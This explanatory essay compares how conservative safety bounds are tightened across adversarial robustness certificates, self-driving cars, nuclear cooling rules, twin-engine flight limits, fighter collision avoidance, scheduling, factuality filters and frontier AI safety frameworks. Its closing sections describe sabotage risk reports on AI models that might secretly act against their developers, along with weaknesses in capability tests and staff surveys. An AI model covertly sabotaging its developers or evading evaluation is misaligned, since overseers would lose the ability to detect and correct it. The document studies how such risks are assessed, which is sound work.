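Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that a certificate shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that gives the same answer for every image would receive a certificate for all of them. If an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that the network classifies it as a speed limit sign, the altered picture may also receive a certificate.

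This objection is weaker if the attacker's power is limited. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the altered image is certified to a distance of 0.64. The original image lies within that distance, so the network would have given it the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the attack did not cause the mistake. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit. In practice, the network's owner rarely knows the limit, and a determined attacker has no reason to stay within it.

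Attackers can also make other kinds of changes, such as rotating a picture slightly. A person would hardly notice, but the rotation changes many colour values by a large amount, so the usual certificates are unlikely to cover it. Publishing the certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend that only people with trusted access to the model see the certificates. They worry most about owners who believe the word "guarantee" and neglect their other defences.

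They also consider the reply that even a partial guarantee improves security. They agree that it can, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction, as they did not measure how owners behave after receiving a certificate. Evidence of real use is also scarce. Cullen and colleagues describe certification projects as still at "low levels of technology readiness", and say that buyers can seldom compare how much computing the different methods need.

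Three related problems discourage the use of certificates. Interval bounds are too loose for accurate networks, smoothing requires many runs of the network for each image, and neither method usually covers rotations. Researchers could make certificates much tighter and still not cover rotations.

### The miles needed to match human drivers

Developers of automated cars have a different difficulty, because the statistical limit they would like is simple to define and fits their product well. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They used the US rate at the time of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With λ as deaths per mile instead of failures per hour, the earlier formula for a clean record gives, at 95% confidence,

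m = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Even a car safer than human drivers could easily fail the test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, and one with a tenth of the rate would have a 74% chance.

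Estimating the death rate itself to within 20% would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, because developers would have to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, and that developers would also need other methods. The limit is loose only because deaths are rare, so the analysis has no excess caution to remove. More money could buy more test cars, but each change to the software raises doubts about whether the earlier miles still count.

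### How Waymo launched without them

Waymo, a self-driving car company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. That month it also published a description of its safety methods, which included analysing hazards, testing on closed tracks, running simulations and driving on public roads with a trained operator ready to take over. Senior staff then judged whether the combined evidence justified the next step.

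Waymo also published its record from 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 miles without them. It counted 47 collisions and lesser contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulations of what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. There were no deaths, but 6.2 million miles was too short a distance to give a useful bound from deaths alone. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit was about 49 deaths per 100 million miles, or 45 times the human rate.

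Starting small limited the total harm, although it could not show that the death rate was low. If the cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have caused fewer than 0.01 deaths on average over 65,000 miles, compared with about 11 over 100 million miles. A company can therefore justify a small trial with weak evidence if it collects better evidence before each expansion and is willing to stop. Waymo expanded city by city, and in San Francisco it carried its own employees before it carried the public.

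Waymo also measured outcomes that are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock gave a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so testers need only about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that their cars match the human rate. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

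This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries than average human drivers in the places where they operate, but weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause an average of about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, with a 25% chance of causing none. Counting deaths also requires deciding who was to blame. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

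Using injury figures to draw a conclusion about deaths means assuming that deaths fall when injuries do. They might not, because people die in different kinds of crash from those that cause most injuries. Waymo's public service also did not use freeways until November 2025, so most of its record provides little evidence about driving at high speed. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, has repeatedly argued that the companies have not yet driven enough miles to show whether their vehicles reduce deaths.

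The comparison with human drivers has weaknesses too. Kusano and several of his co-authors work for Waymo. People do not report every minor crash to the police, so the researchers estimated how many were missing from the human figures. This matters less for serious injuries. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober person driving a new car with automatic braking.

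A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal. Waymo issued a software recall in December. Counting injuries would not have revealed the fault, because the incidents had caused no reported injuries.

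## Tightening the bound, and how the recovered margin is used

An organisation can tighten the bound instead of accepting weaker evidence. This requires better data, a better model or a better sensor, and it lowers U without changing the true risk p or the threshold T. Somebody then has to decide how to use the recovered margin. In nuclear power, civil aviation and software, people have mostly used it to get more from their systems, such as more electricity or more direct routes. The best evidence that a tighter bound makes people more willing to accept a safeguard comes from fighter aircraft.

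### Prescribed caution in reactor cooling

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear power plant, cooling water escapes and the fuel heats up. An emergency system must then flood the core before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, gets too hot. US rules adopted in 1974 limited the cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Appendix K of the rules specified how plant owners had to calculate that temperature.

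According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), owners had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, that radioactive decay in the fuel produced 20% more heat than the standard figure, and that the most damaging single failure had disabled part of the cooling equipment. Experiments later suggested that this method overstated the peak temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit.

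In 1988, the NRC let owners use a realistic model instead (Federal Register, 1988). They had to compare the model with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability that the temperature would stay below the limit. The NRC considered 95% high enough. Its advisory committee, the ACRS (1988), noted that the temperature limit itself would remain, so the rule tightened the bound without raising the limit.

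The NRC wanted to lift restrictions that made electricity more expensive. It estimated that a 5% increase in power would save between $18 million and $127 million per plant in replacement energy. One objector argued that the rule was illegal because it rested only on cost savings, and that there was nothing wrong with large safety allowances. The NRC replied that the allowances had been right in 1974, when nobody knew much about how emergency cooling would perform, but that keeping them after years of research would use up money and effort that could improve safety elsewhere.

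The NRC reasoned that a 5% power increase would add less than 5% to the radioactive material that a meltdown could release. It also considered large pipe breaks so unlikely that the choice of method hardly affected the risk to the public. Some plants might become safer, because designers could rearrange the fuel to reduce radiation damage to the reactor vessel. Others might reduce their emergency cooling equipment. The NRC concluded that the net effect would differ from plant to plant. Large breaks are too rare for this judgement to be checked against operating experience.

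The old slack had also compensated for a known error. One formula in Appendix K overstated how fast heat leaves the fuel under certain conditions, and so made the calculated temperature too low. The NRC let owners keep the formula in models it had already approved, because the models as a whole were very cautious. Owners had to stop using it under those conditions once other changes lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F (28°C) or more. Analysts who remove caution from one part of a calculation therefore need to recheck errors elsewhere that the caution had made harmless.

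### Why 59 runs are enough

A realistic model has many uncertain inputs, such as the reactor's power at the moment of the break. Analysts can assign probabilities to each input's possible values, then repeatedly draw a set of values at random and run the program with them. They want a temperature that they can be 95% confident is at or above the 95th percentile of the results.

Each run has a 95% chance of giving a temperature below the 95th percentile. The chance that 59 independent runs all do so is

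0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The chance that all 59 runs fall below the 95th percentile is less than 5%, so the analysts can be 95% confident that the hottest run is at or above it. With 58 runs the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high. The calculation is the same as for a series of trials with no failures, with "hotter than the 95th percentile" in place of "failure". The number of runs does not depend on how many uncertain inputs the model has.

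The hottest of 59 runs is usually well above the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the method on a bell curve. Its 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 59 values averaged 2.313, which is 41% further from the mean. The fourth-highest of 153 values gives the same confidence and averaged 1.989, which is 21% further.

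Suppose the calculated peak temperatures average 1,000°C with a standard deviation of 100°C. Their 95th percentile is about 1,165°C, comfortably below the limit of 1,204°C. The hottest of 59 runs would average 1,231°C, so an owner who used this method would usually fail the test. The fourth-hottest of 153 would average 1,199°C, just under the limit. By running the program 94 more times, the owner gains 32°C of margin, on average, without changing the plant or adding an assumption.

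The 95% covers only the uncertainty that analysts put into the model. If the model leaves out something important about how water returns to the core, all 59 runs will contain the same error.

### Power from better flow meters

Twelve years after the 1988 rule, most cooling evaluations still followed Appendix K rather than the realistic method, according to the NRC. But owners had become interested in Appendix K's assumption of a 102% power level. The NRC searched the record of the original rule and found no stated basis for the extra 2%. It concluded that the allowance was meant only to cover errors in measuring the reactor's power.

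Operators calculate a nuclear reactor's heat output largely from the flow of water into the steam generators or reactor, and newer meters measure that flow more accurately. For example, a reactor may be licensed to produce 3,000 megawatts of heat, with its accident analysis done at 3,060 to allow for measurement error. If new meters limit the error to 0.4%, the owner can apply to run the reactor at about 3,048 megawatts, because adding 0.4% gives 3,060 again. The reactor then produces 1.6% more heat with no change to the accident analysis.

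One owner had already obtained an exemption from the 2% allowance, and the NRC expected others to ask for one. In 2000 the NRC changed the rule so that any owner could use a smaller figure if they could justify it. A formal exemption is a kind of bypass, so the better measurements raised output and also allowed owners to comply with the rule instead of bypassing it.

NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists 172 approved increases, which together added about 8,000 megawatts of electricity. Better measurement accounted for 73 of them, which ranged from 0.4% to 1.7% and provided about a seventh of the extra heat output. At Catawba in South Carolina, for example, Power Magazine reported that one reactor's capacity would rise from 1,167 to 1,187 megawatts. Most of the remaining increases were between 4% and 20%. NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* puts those up to about 7% in a separate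 category, which uses capacity already in the plant's design, so the total does not measure what tighter analysis achieved.

The gain depends on the meters being as accurate as their makers believe. In August 2003 a manufacturer told the Byron plant in Illinois about discrepancies in its ultrasonic flow readings, according to an NRC incident report (2003). According to another NRC report, the second of Byron's two reactors might have exceeded its licensed power by an estimated 0.6%. The operators reduced power at both reactors.

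Byron was using the meters to recover output lost because its older instruments had degraded, not to raise its licensed power. In its *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), the NRC acknowledged that staff had not specifically reviewed this use. The same doubts soon affected a licensed increase at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. The NRC had allowed the plant to go from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat in January 2004, but the owner gave up the increase in May, before using it, because its flow meter might not be accurate enough.

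The effect on safety at Byron was probably small. The NRC estimates that 1% more power raises the peak cladding temperature in an accident by about 15°F (8°C), so 0.6% more would add about 5°C. But the error did reduce the safety margin, and the operators had no reason to suspect it until the manufacturer wrote to them.

### Longer routes for twin-engine airliners

The FAA long required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. The limit did not depend on how reliable the engines were. To comply, airlines flew indirect routes over oceans or used aircraft with three or four engines.

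From the 1980s, the FAA allowed longer diversions if manufacturers and airlines could show that engines rarely shut down in flight. For a limit of up to 120 minutes, the FAA's *Appendix K* (unrelated to the nuclear rules of the same name) normally requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience with the specific combination of aircraft and engine. The worldwide fleet must also have averaged no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over the latest 12 months. Defense Daily reported in the early 2000s that a 180-minute limit required a rate of 0.02, that the fleet was achieving about 0.01, and that some Boeing 777 flights could go up to 207 minutes from an airport.

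A lower shutdown rate can justify a longer diversion. In an eight-hour flight, two engines run for a total of 16 engine-hours. If engines fail independently at a rate λ per hour, the chance that one shuts down is about 16λ. The chance that the other then fails during a diversion of t hours is λt, so the chance of losing both is about 16λ²t. Halving the shutdown rate cuts this risk to a quarter, so the diversion time could then double and the risk would still be half what it was.

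| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines, per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.05 | 4 |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 8 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.5 |

An aircraft with a rate of 0.02 that is three hours from an airport is therefore less likely to lose both engines than one with a rate of 0.05 that is an hour away.

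This approach also avoids having to test for very rare failures. Airlines would need more than 150 million flights without a double failure to show directly that one happens in fewer than 1.9 of every 100 million flights. Single shutdowns are far more common. An engine that just met the 120-minute requirement would have about 12 in 250,000 hours, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The FAA could use the single-shutdown rate to calculate the double-failure rate, but only by assuming that the engines fail independently.

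That assumption is not always true. Both engines stop if the aircraft runs out of fuel, and a mechanic may make the same mistake on each. Longer diversions also increase the danger from problems unrelated to the engines. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that wrote the programme into regulation, therefore also deals with running out of fuel, fires in the cargo hold and loss of cabin pressure. As well as relaxing a limit, the rule extended special requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines that fly more than 180 minutes from an airport, as FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) explains.

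According to Boeing (2015), the result is that suitably equipped twin-engine aircraft can fly between almost any two points on Earth. Boeing sells these aircraft and so has an interest in praising their safety, but the reported shutdown rate supports that praise as far as the engines are concerned. The programme gave manufacturers and airlines a commercial reason to make engines more reliable, since a better record opened more routes. In the nuclear case, by contrast, the new calculation did not make the plant safer.

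### Waiting until the last moment to take control

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious. Older F-16s had a system that could only warn the pilot to pull up. A former pilot writing for SOFREP, a military news site, recalls that the warnings usually came late and that the system also gave nuisance alarms.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft out of danger itself. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, its designers ranked preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. A pilot flying low on purpose cannot have the aircraft pull up unexpectedly, and would have good reason to switch off a system that often did this. Coverity made a similar choice when it preferred fewer false reports to finding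 more mistakes, though a case that Auto GCAS misses can kill the pilot.

The designers could delay the trigger because an automatic system does not have to wait for a human to react. Suppose an aircraft dives at 200 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees, and the system can pull up at five times the force of gravity. The aircraft follows a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres and loses roughly 140 metres of height before it levels out. If the pilot needs two seconds to respond to a warning, the aircraft drops another 200 metres, so the warning must sound at 340 metres. An automatic system can wait until 140 metres, plus an allowance for errors in its map and sensors. A pilot who intends to level out at 150 metres would therefore hear a needless warning from the warning system, while the automatic system might not interfere.

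The height needed for the pull-up rises with the square of the speed. For a 60-degree dive at 300 metres per second, the same calculation gives about 1,150 metres. Popular Science describes two real activations at similar heights, both after pilots lost consciousness during high-force manoeuvres over Nevada. The system took over at about 790 metres above the ground in one case and 1,220 metres in the other. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery.

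The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, gives a later count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. These organisations developed or sell the system, and some of the pilots might have recovered without it, though this is much less likely for a pilot who was unconscious in a dive. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions, which cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths, but this estimate is not a comparison of crash rates before and after the system was introduced.

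*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* found that the trust of test pilots who helped to develop the system depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations, recovery manoeuvres like those a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Ho, Skoog and colleagues also examined the influence of the pilots' culture and organisation. These case studies cannot separate the effect of a tighter trigger from that of familiar manoeuvres or good training, and test pilots may judge a system they worked on more favourably than other pilots would. The system still saved pilots, so the delay did not make it useless. Here the designers used the recovered margin to avoid interfering with pilots, and safety appears to have improved.

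### Two time estimates for one program

Aircraft computers often run programs of very different importance on the same processor. If engineers reserve enough time for the worst case of every program, the processor may stand idle for much of the flight. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, proposed giving each program several time limits, each backed by a different level of evidence. In this approach, which researchers call mixed-criticality scheduling, engineers use more cautious limits when checking the deadlines of more important programs.

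The following example adapts one of Vestal's. A processor runs a flight-control program, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and a less important display.

| Program | Due every | Ordinary estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 40 ms | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Display | 20 ms | 8 ms | 16 ms |

By cautious estimates, flight control needs 15 milliseconds in every 40 and the display needs 32. That makes 47, so the engineers would have to buy a faster processor or remove a program.

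Vestal's method lets flight control interrupt the display, so by the cautious estimate flight control finishes within 15 milliseconds, however long the display takes. The engineers check the display with the ordinary estimates. It may have to wait 10 milliseconds for flight control and then needs 8 of its own, so it finishes within 18, under its limit of 20. Both programs pass on the existing processor.

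The priority order matters as well as the estimates. Engineers commonly give priority to the program with the shorter deadline, which here is the display. If the display took its full 16 milliseconds each time, flight control would get only 8 milliseconds in every 40 and miss its deadline.

The display is no longer guaranteed to finish on time in the worst case. If flight control takes 15 milliseconds, the display finishes after 23 milliseconds, which is late. Guo (2018) explains in *Uniprocessor Mixed Criticality Scheduling* that many such systems may drop the less important work altogether when an important program overruns its usual time. The engineers have only stopped reserving flight control's unused time when they check the display, so the cautious limit on flight control is as loose as before.

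Vestal, of the aerospace company Honeywell, tried the method on data from three aircraft systems. He measured how much longer every program could run before one missed a deadline. In one system, this margin rose from 8% to 20%, an 11% gain in usable capacity. In the other two, the gains were 42% and 59%, most of which required splitting important programs into short slices so they could run ahead of less important ones.

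These figures show what engineers could do, but not whether they did it. The companies had not collected their data for this purpose, so Vestal had to guess which estimates to use for each level, and he calls the results suggestive but not conclusive. He also assumed that more important programs get looser limits, but the one system he describes in detail does not clearly support this. In that system, the time reserved exceeded the longest measured time by an average of about 17% for the most important programs and 18% for the least important. However, engineers test important programs more thoroughly, so the measured times for those programs may already be closer to the true worst case.

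### Removing doubtful claims from an AI's answers

A language model's answer may contain ten claims, of which nine are true. A developer who wants a guarantee that answers contain no false claims could withhold the whole answer, or could remove only the doubtful parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, did the latter with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses checked examples to set a cut-off. Their procedure has four steps:

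1. Split each answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often it reappears when the model answers the question again.
2. Take a set of answers that people have checked, and find the lowest cut-off for each that would remove all its false claims.
3. Sort these cut-offs and choose one high enough for the target. With 99 checked answers and a target of 90%, this is the 90th from the bottom.
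4. Remove every claim that scores below this cut-off from new answers.

If the new question is of the same kind as the 99 checked ones, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest of theirs, in which case the filter removes every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then removes more true claims along with the false ones.

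Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three collections. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims, and the filter had to remove about half of all the claims to raise this to 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. In mathematics, removing about a tenth produced a similar improvement. In a biography of a Canadian journalist, the filter deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about literary prize nominations, but kept the claims about his newspaper career and his teaching.

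The guarantee holds only on average over all questions. Suppose four-fifths of users ask about famous people and get fully correct answers 95% of the time, while the rest ask about obscure people and get fully correct answers only 20% of the time. The overall figure is 80%, so the filter meets its target, but a user who asks about an obscure person has little protection.

Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group of questions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that small groups then need more cautious cut-offs and keep fewer claims. To keep more, its method combines the estimated probabilities of the claims in an answer. Five independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true have a 95% chance of all being true, but adding a sixth that is 70% likely lowers this to 67%. For a target of 90%, the best filter would remove only the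 sixth. In practice, the probabilities are estimates from other language models, so the method still uses checked examples to set the cut-off. If the estimates are wrong, the filter removes more text than necessary, but the average guarantee still holds.

Other ways of keeping more text do weaken the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried guaranteeing only that a certain share of the remaining claims would be true, but found little benefit. They checked claims by hand, but later researchers have saved labour by using software to decide which claims are true. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if a scoring function finds enough support for it in a reference text. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses a small OpenAI model to label claims. With automatic labels, the guarantee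 covers what the software labels as true, and the software's mistakes carry over into every filtered answer.

Looking up documents before answering has not removed the tradeoff. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studied models that search several times for one answer, and found that stricter targets generally meant keeping fewer claims or returning nothing. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026) found the same pattern in AI agents that choose their own searches. Under stricter targets, fewer answers contained any claims, but those that did were more often fully supported by evidence. The paper reports both figures, which are needed because an empty answer contains no false claims and counts as a success, so a developer could meet any target by deleting every claim.

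## AI labs when tests cannot rule a danger out

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter judges an AI's answers one at a time, but a developer also has to decide whether a whole model is safe enough to release. The largest AI companies make this decision under published policies called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers cannot test for this directly, because the test would be an attempt to make the weapon, so they give the model easier, harmless tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do.

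### How a rule-out test works

A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is clearly below a threshold. For example, a model that gets basic laboratory questions wrong is unlikely to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, so failing the test is reassuring. Passing it shows little, because a model that answers the questions correctly may still be no help when a cell culture dies for no obvious reason.

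A pass is weak evidence that a model is safe, and how weak depends on how many harmless models also pass. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and dangerous models pass the test 99% of the time.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance of danger if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 11% |

In the last row, a pass raises the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to 11%. A fail would still be reassuring, but few models now fail. Researchers call such a test saturated, and any upper bound on risk that developers derive from it is close to uninformative.

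A model's failure on a test helps rule out a danger only if the testers got the model to do its best. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will usually fail a single attempt, but it has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once in ten. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its online record of changes to its framework that some of its tests had left out basic techniques (Anthropic, 2026). Testers had not always let the model reason step by step, or try several times and submit its best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. Still, a rule-out test with this flaw is unsound because it can clear a model that has the dangerous ability, and the error can't be detected from the result alone.

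### Safeguards without proof of danger

In 2025, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into numbered levels. The third level was mainly a defence against people with modest resources and expertise who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic built filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The level also required better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

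Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. It had been able to rule out that earlier models had crossed the threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use websites and carry out tasks. It treated the system as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

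Both companies acted on the upper bound rather than a best guess, but they complied by making the product safer instead of withholding it. Customers could use Claude Opus 4 on the day Anthropic announced the precaution, whereas a medical device that fails its trials stays off the market.

By February 2026, the doubt about biological risk had lasted nine months. In a post about the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too easy to support a strong argument that the risk was high.

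To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work instead of answering questions about it. The results were ambiguous too. Such trials need many participants because few beginners succeed at difficult laboratory work, with or without help. If 9 of 100 beginners completed a procedure with a model's help and 6 of 100 did so without it, the model would seem to have raised the success rate by half, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of almost half to a fourfold rise.

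Such studies also take so long, according to Anthropic, that more powerful models are available before they finish. A clear finding that an old model helps beginners would probably apply to its successors, but a finding that it doesn't help would be weak evidence that they don't either. Quick tests can rule a danger out but can hardly confirm it, and Anthropic's models had become too capable for these tests to rule it out.

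Anthropic took precautions with its own models because it was uncertain whether they were dangerous. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors, but it concedes that its internal doubts made a weak case for action across the industry. The earlier examples did not show this drawback of precaution, because an engineer who reinforces a beam after an uncertain calculation does not have to convince other builders to do the same.

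### Asking the staff

A second threshold concerns AI research. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up development so much that people could no longer check each new system properly. At the end of 2025, this threshold in Anthropic's framework was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

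Anthropic's automated tests of research ability were close to saturation when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so it also surveyed 18 staff who used the model heavily. None thought it could replace a junior researcher, but their median estimate was that it had roughly doubled their output. The mean was more than threefold because a few people gave very high figures. The two findings are compatible because a tool can double a researcher's output without being able to do the job alone.

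A discussion on the user wunan's page on the forum LessWrong repeats the productivity figures but gives a reason to doubt them, which is that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence for this is a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. Experienced programmers in the trial took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. If staff misjudge how much AI has already helped them, their forecasts of what a model could do with better software around it deserve even less trust.

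A staff survey was the main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was below the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey, which sixteen people answered. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

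Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct the statement.

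The wording of the answer options is a bigger problem than the miscount. Someone who put the chance at 49% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%, so sixteen such answers cannot show that the chance is low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The way Anthropic ran the survey could also have pushed answers in one direction. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Only people whose answers implied a higher risk received follow-up questions, so nobody would have found out if any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in a way that made the risk look lower. METR read summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure.

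METR also objected to the reasoning behind the question, because a model could be below the threshold and still create the risk that the threshold was meant to catch. AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. The work would not be fully automated, but progress might be much faster and the danger just as great.

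Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, then, although its published evidence did not establish it. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication under the terms of this pilot, but it allowed METR to publish without any redactions.)

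### Sabotage risk reports

Anthropic had anticipated this weakness in the evidence, writing in February 2026 that confidently ruling out the research threshold was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports cover the risk that a model will secretly act against its developer or users in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

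METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's first report of this kind, which argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented its evidence clearly.

A sabotage report covers much of what the framework required in an affirmative case for models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore take the precaution without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response when a test is no longer conclusive, because the argument then rests on what the model is likely to do and who would notice, rather than on what it can do.

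Anthropic made different official decisions about the two thresholds. In biology, it could not rule the danger out, so it acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. In AI research, it was nearly as unsure but formally determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and then volunteered a report. The published record does not explain the difference. Staff may have been more confident about AI research than about biology. Another possibility is that a company has more reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed when the obligations that follow are heavier or less clear.

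### A threshold at twice the speed

When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it defined the research threshold by the pace of AI progress. A model would cross the threshold if it helped compress two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic later clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The two can differ because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

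In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

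In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

METR published this review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the larger study at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment,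 but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data and method.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
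| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
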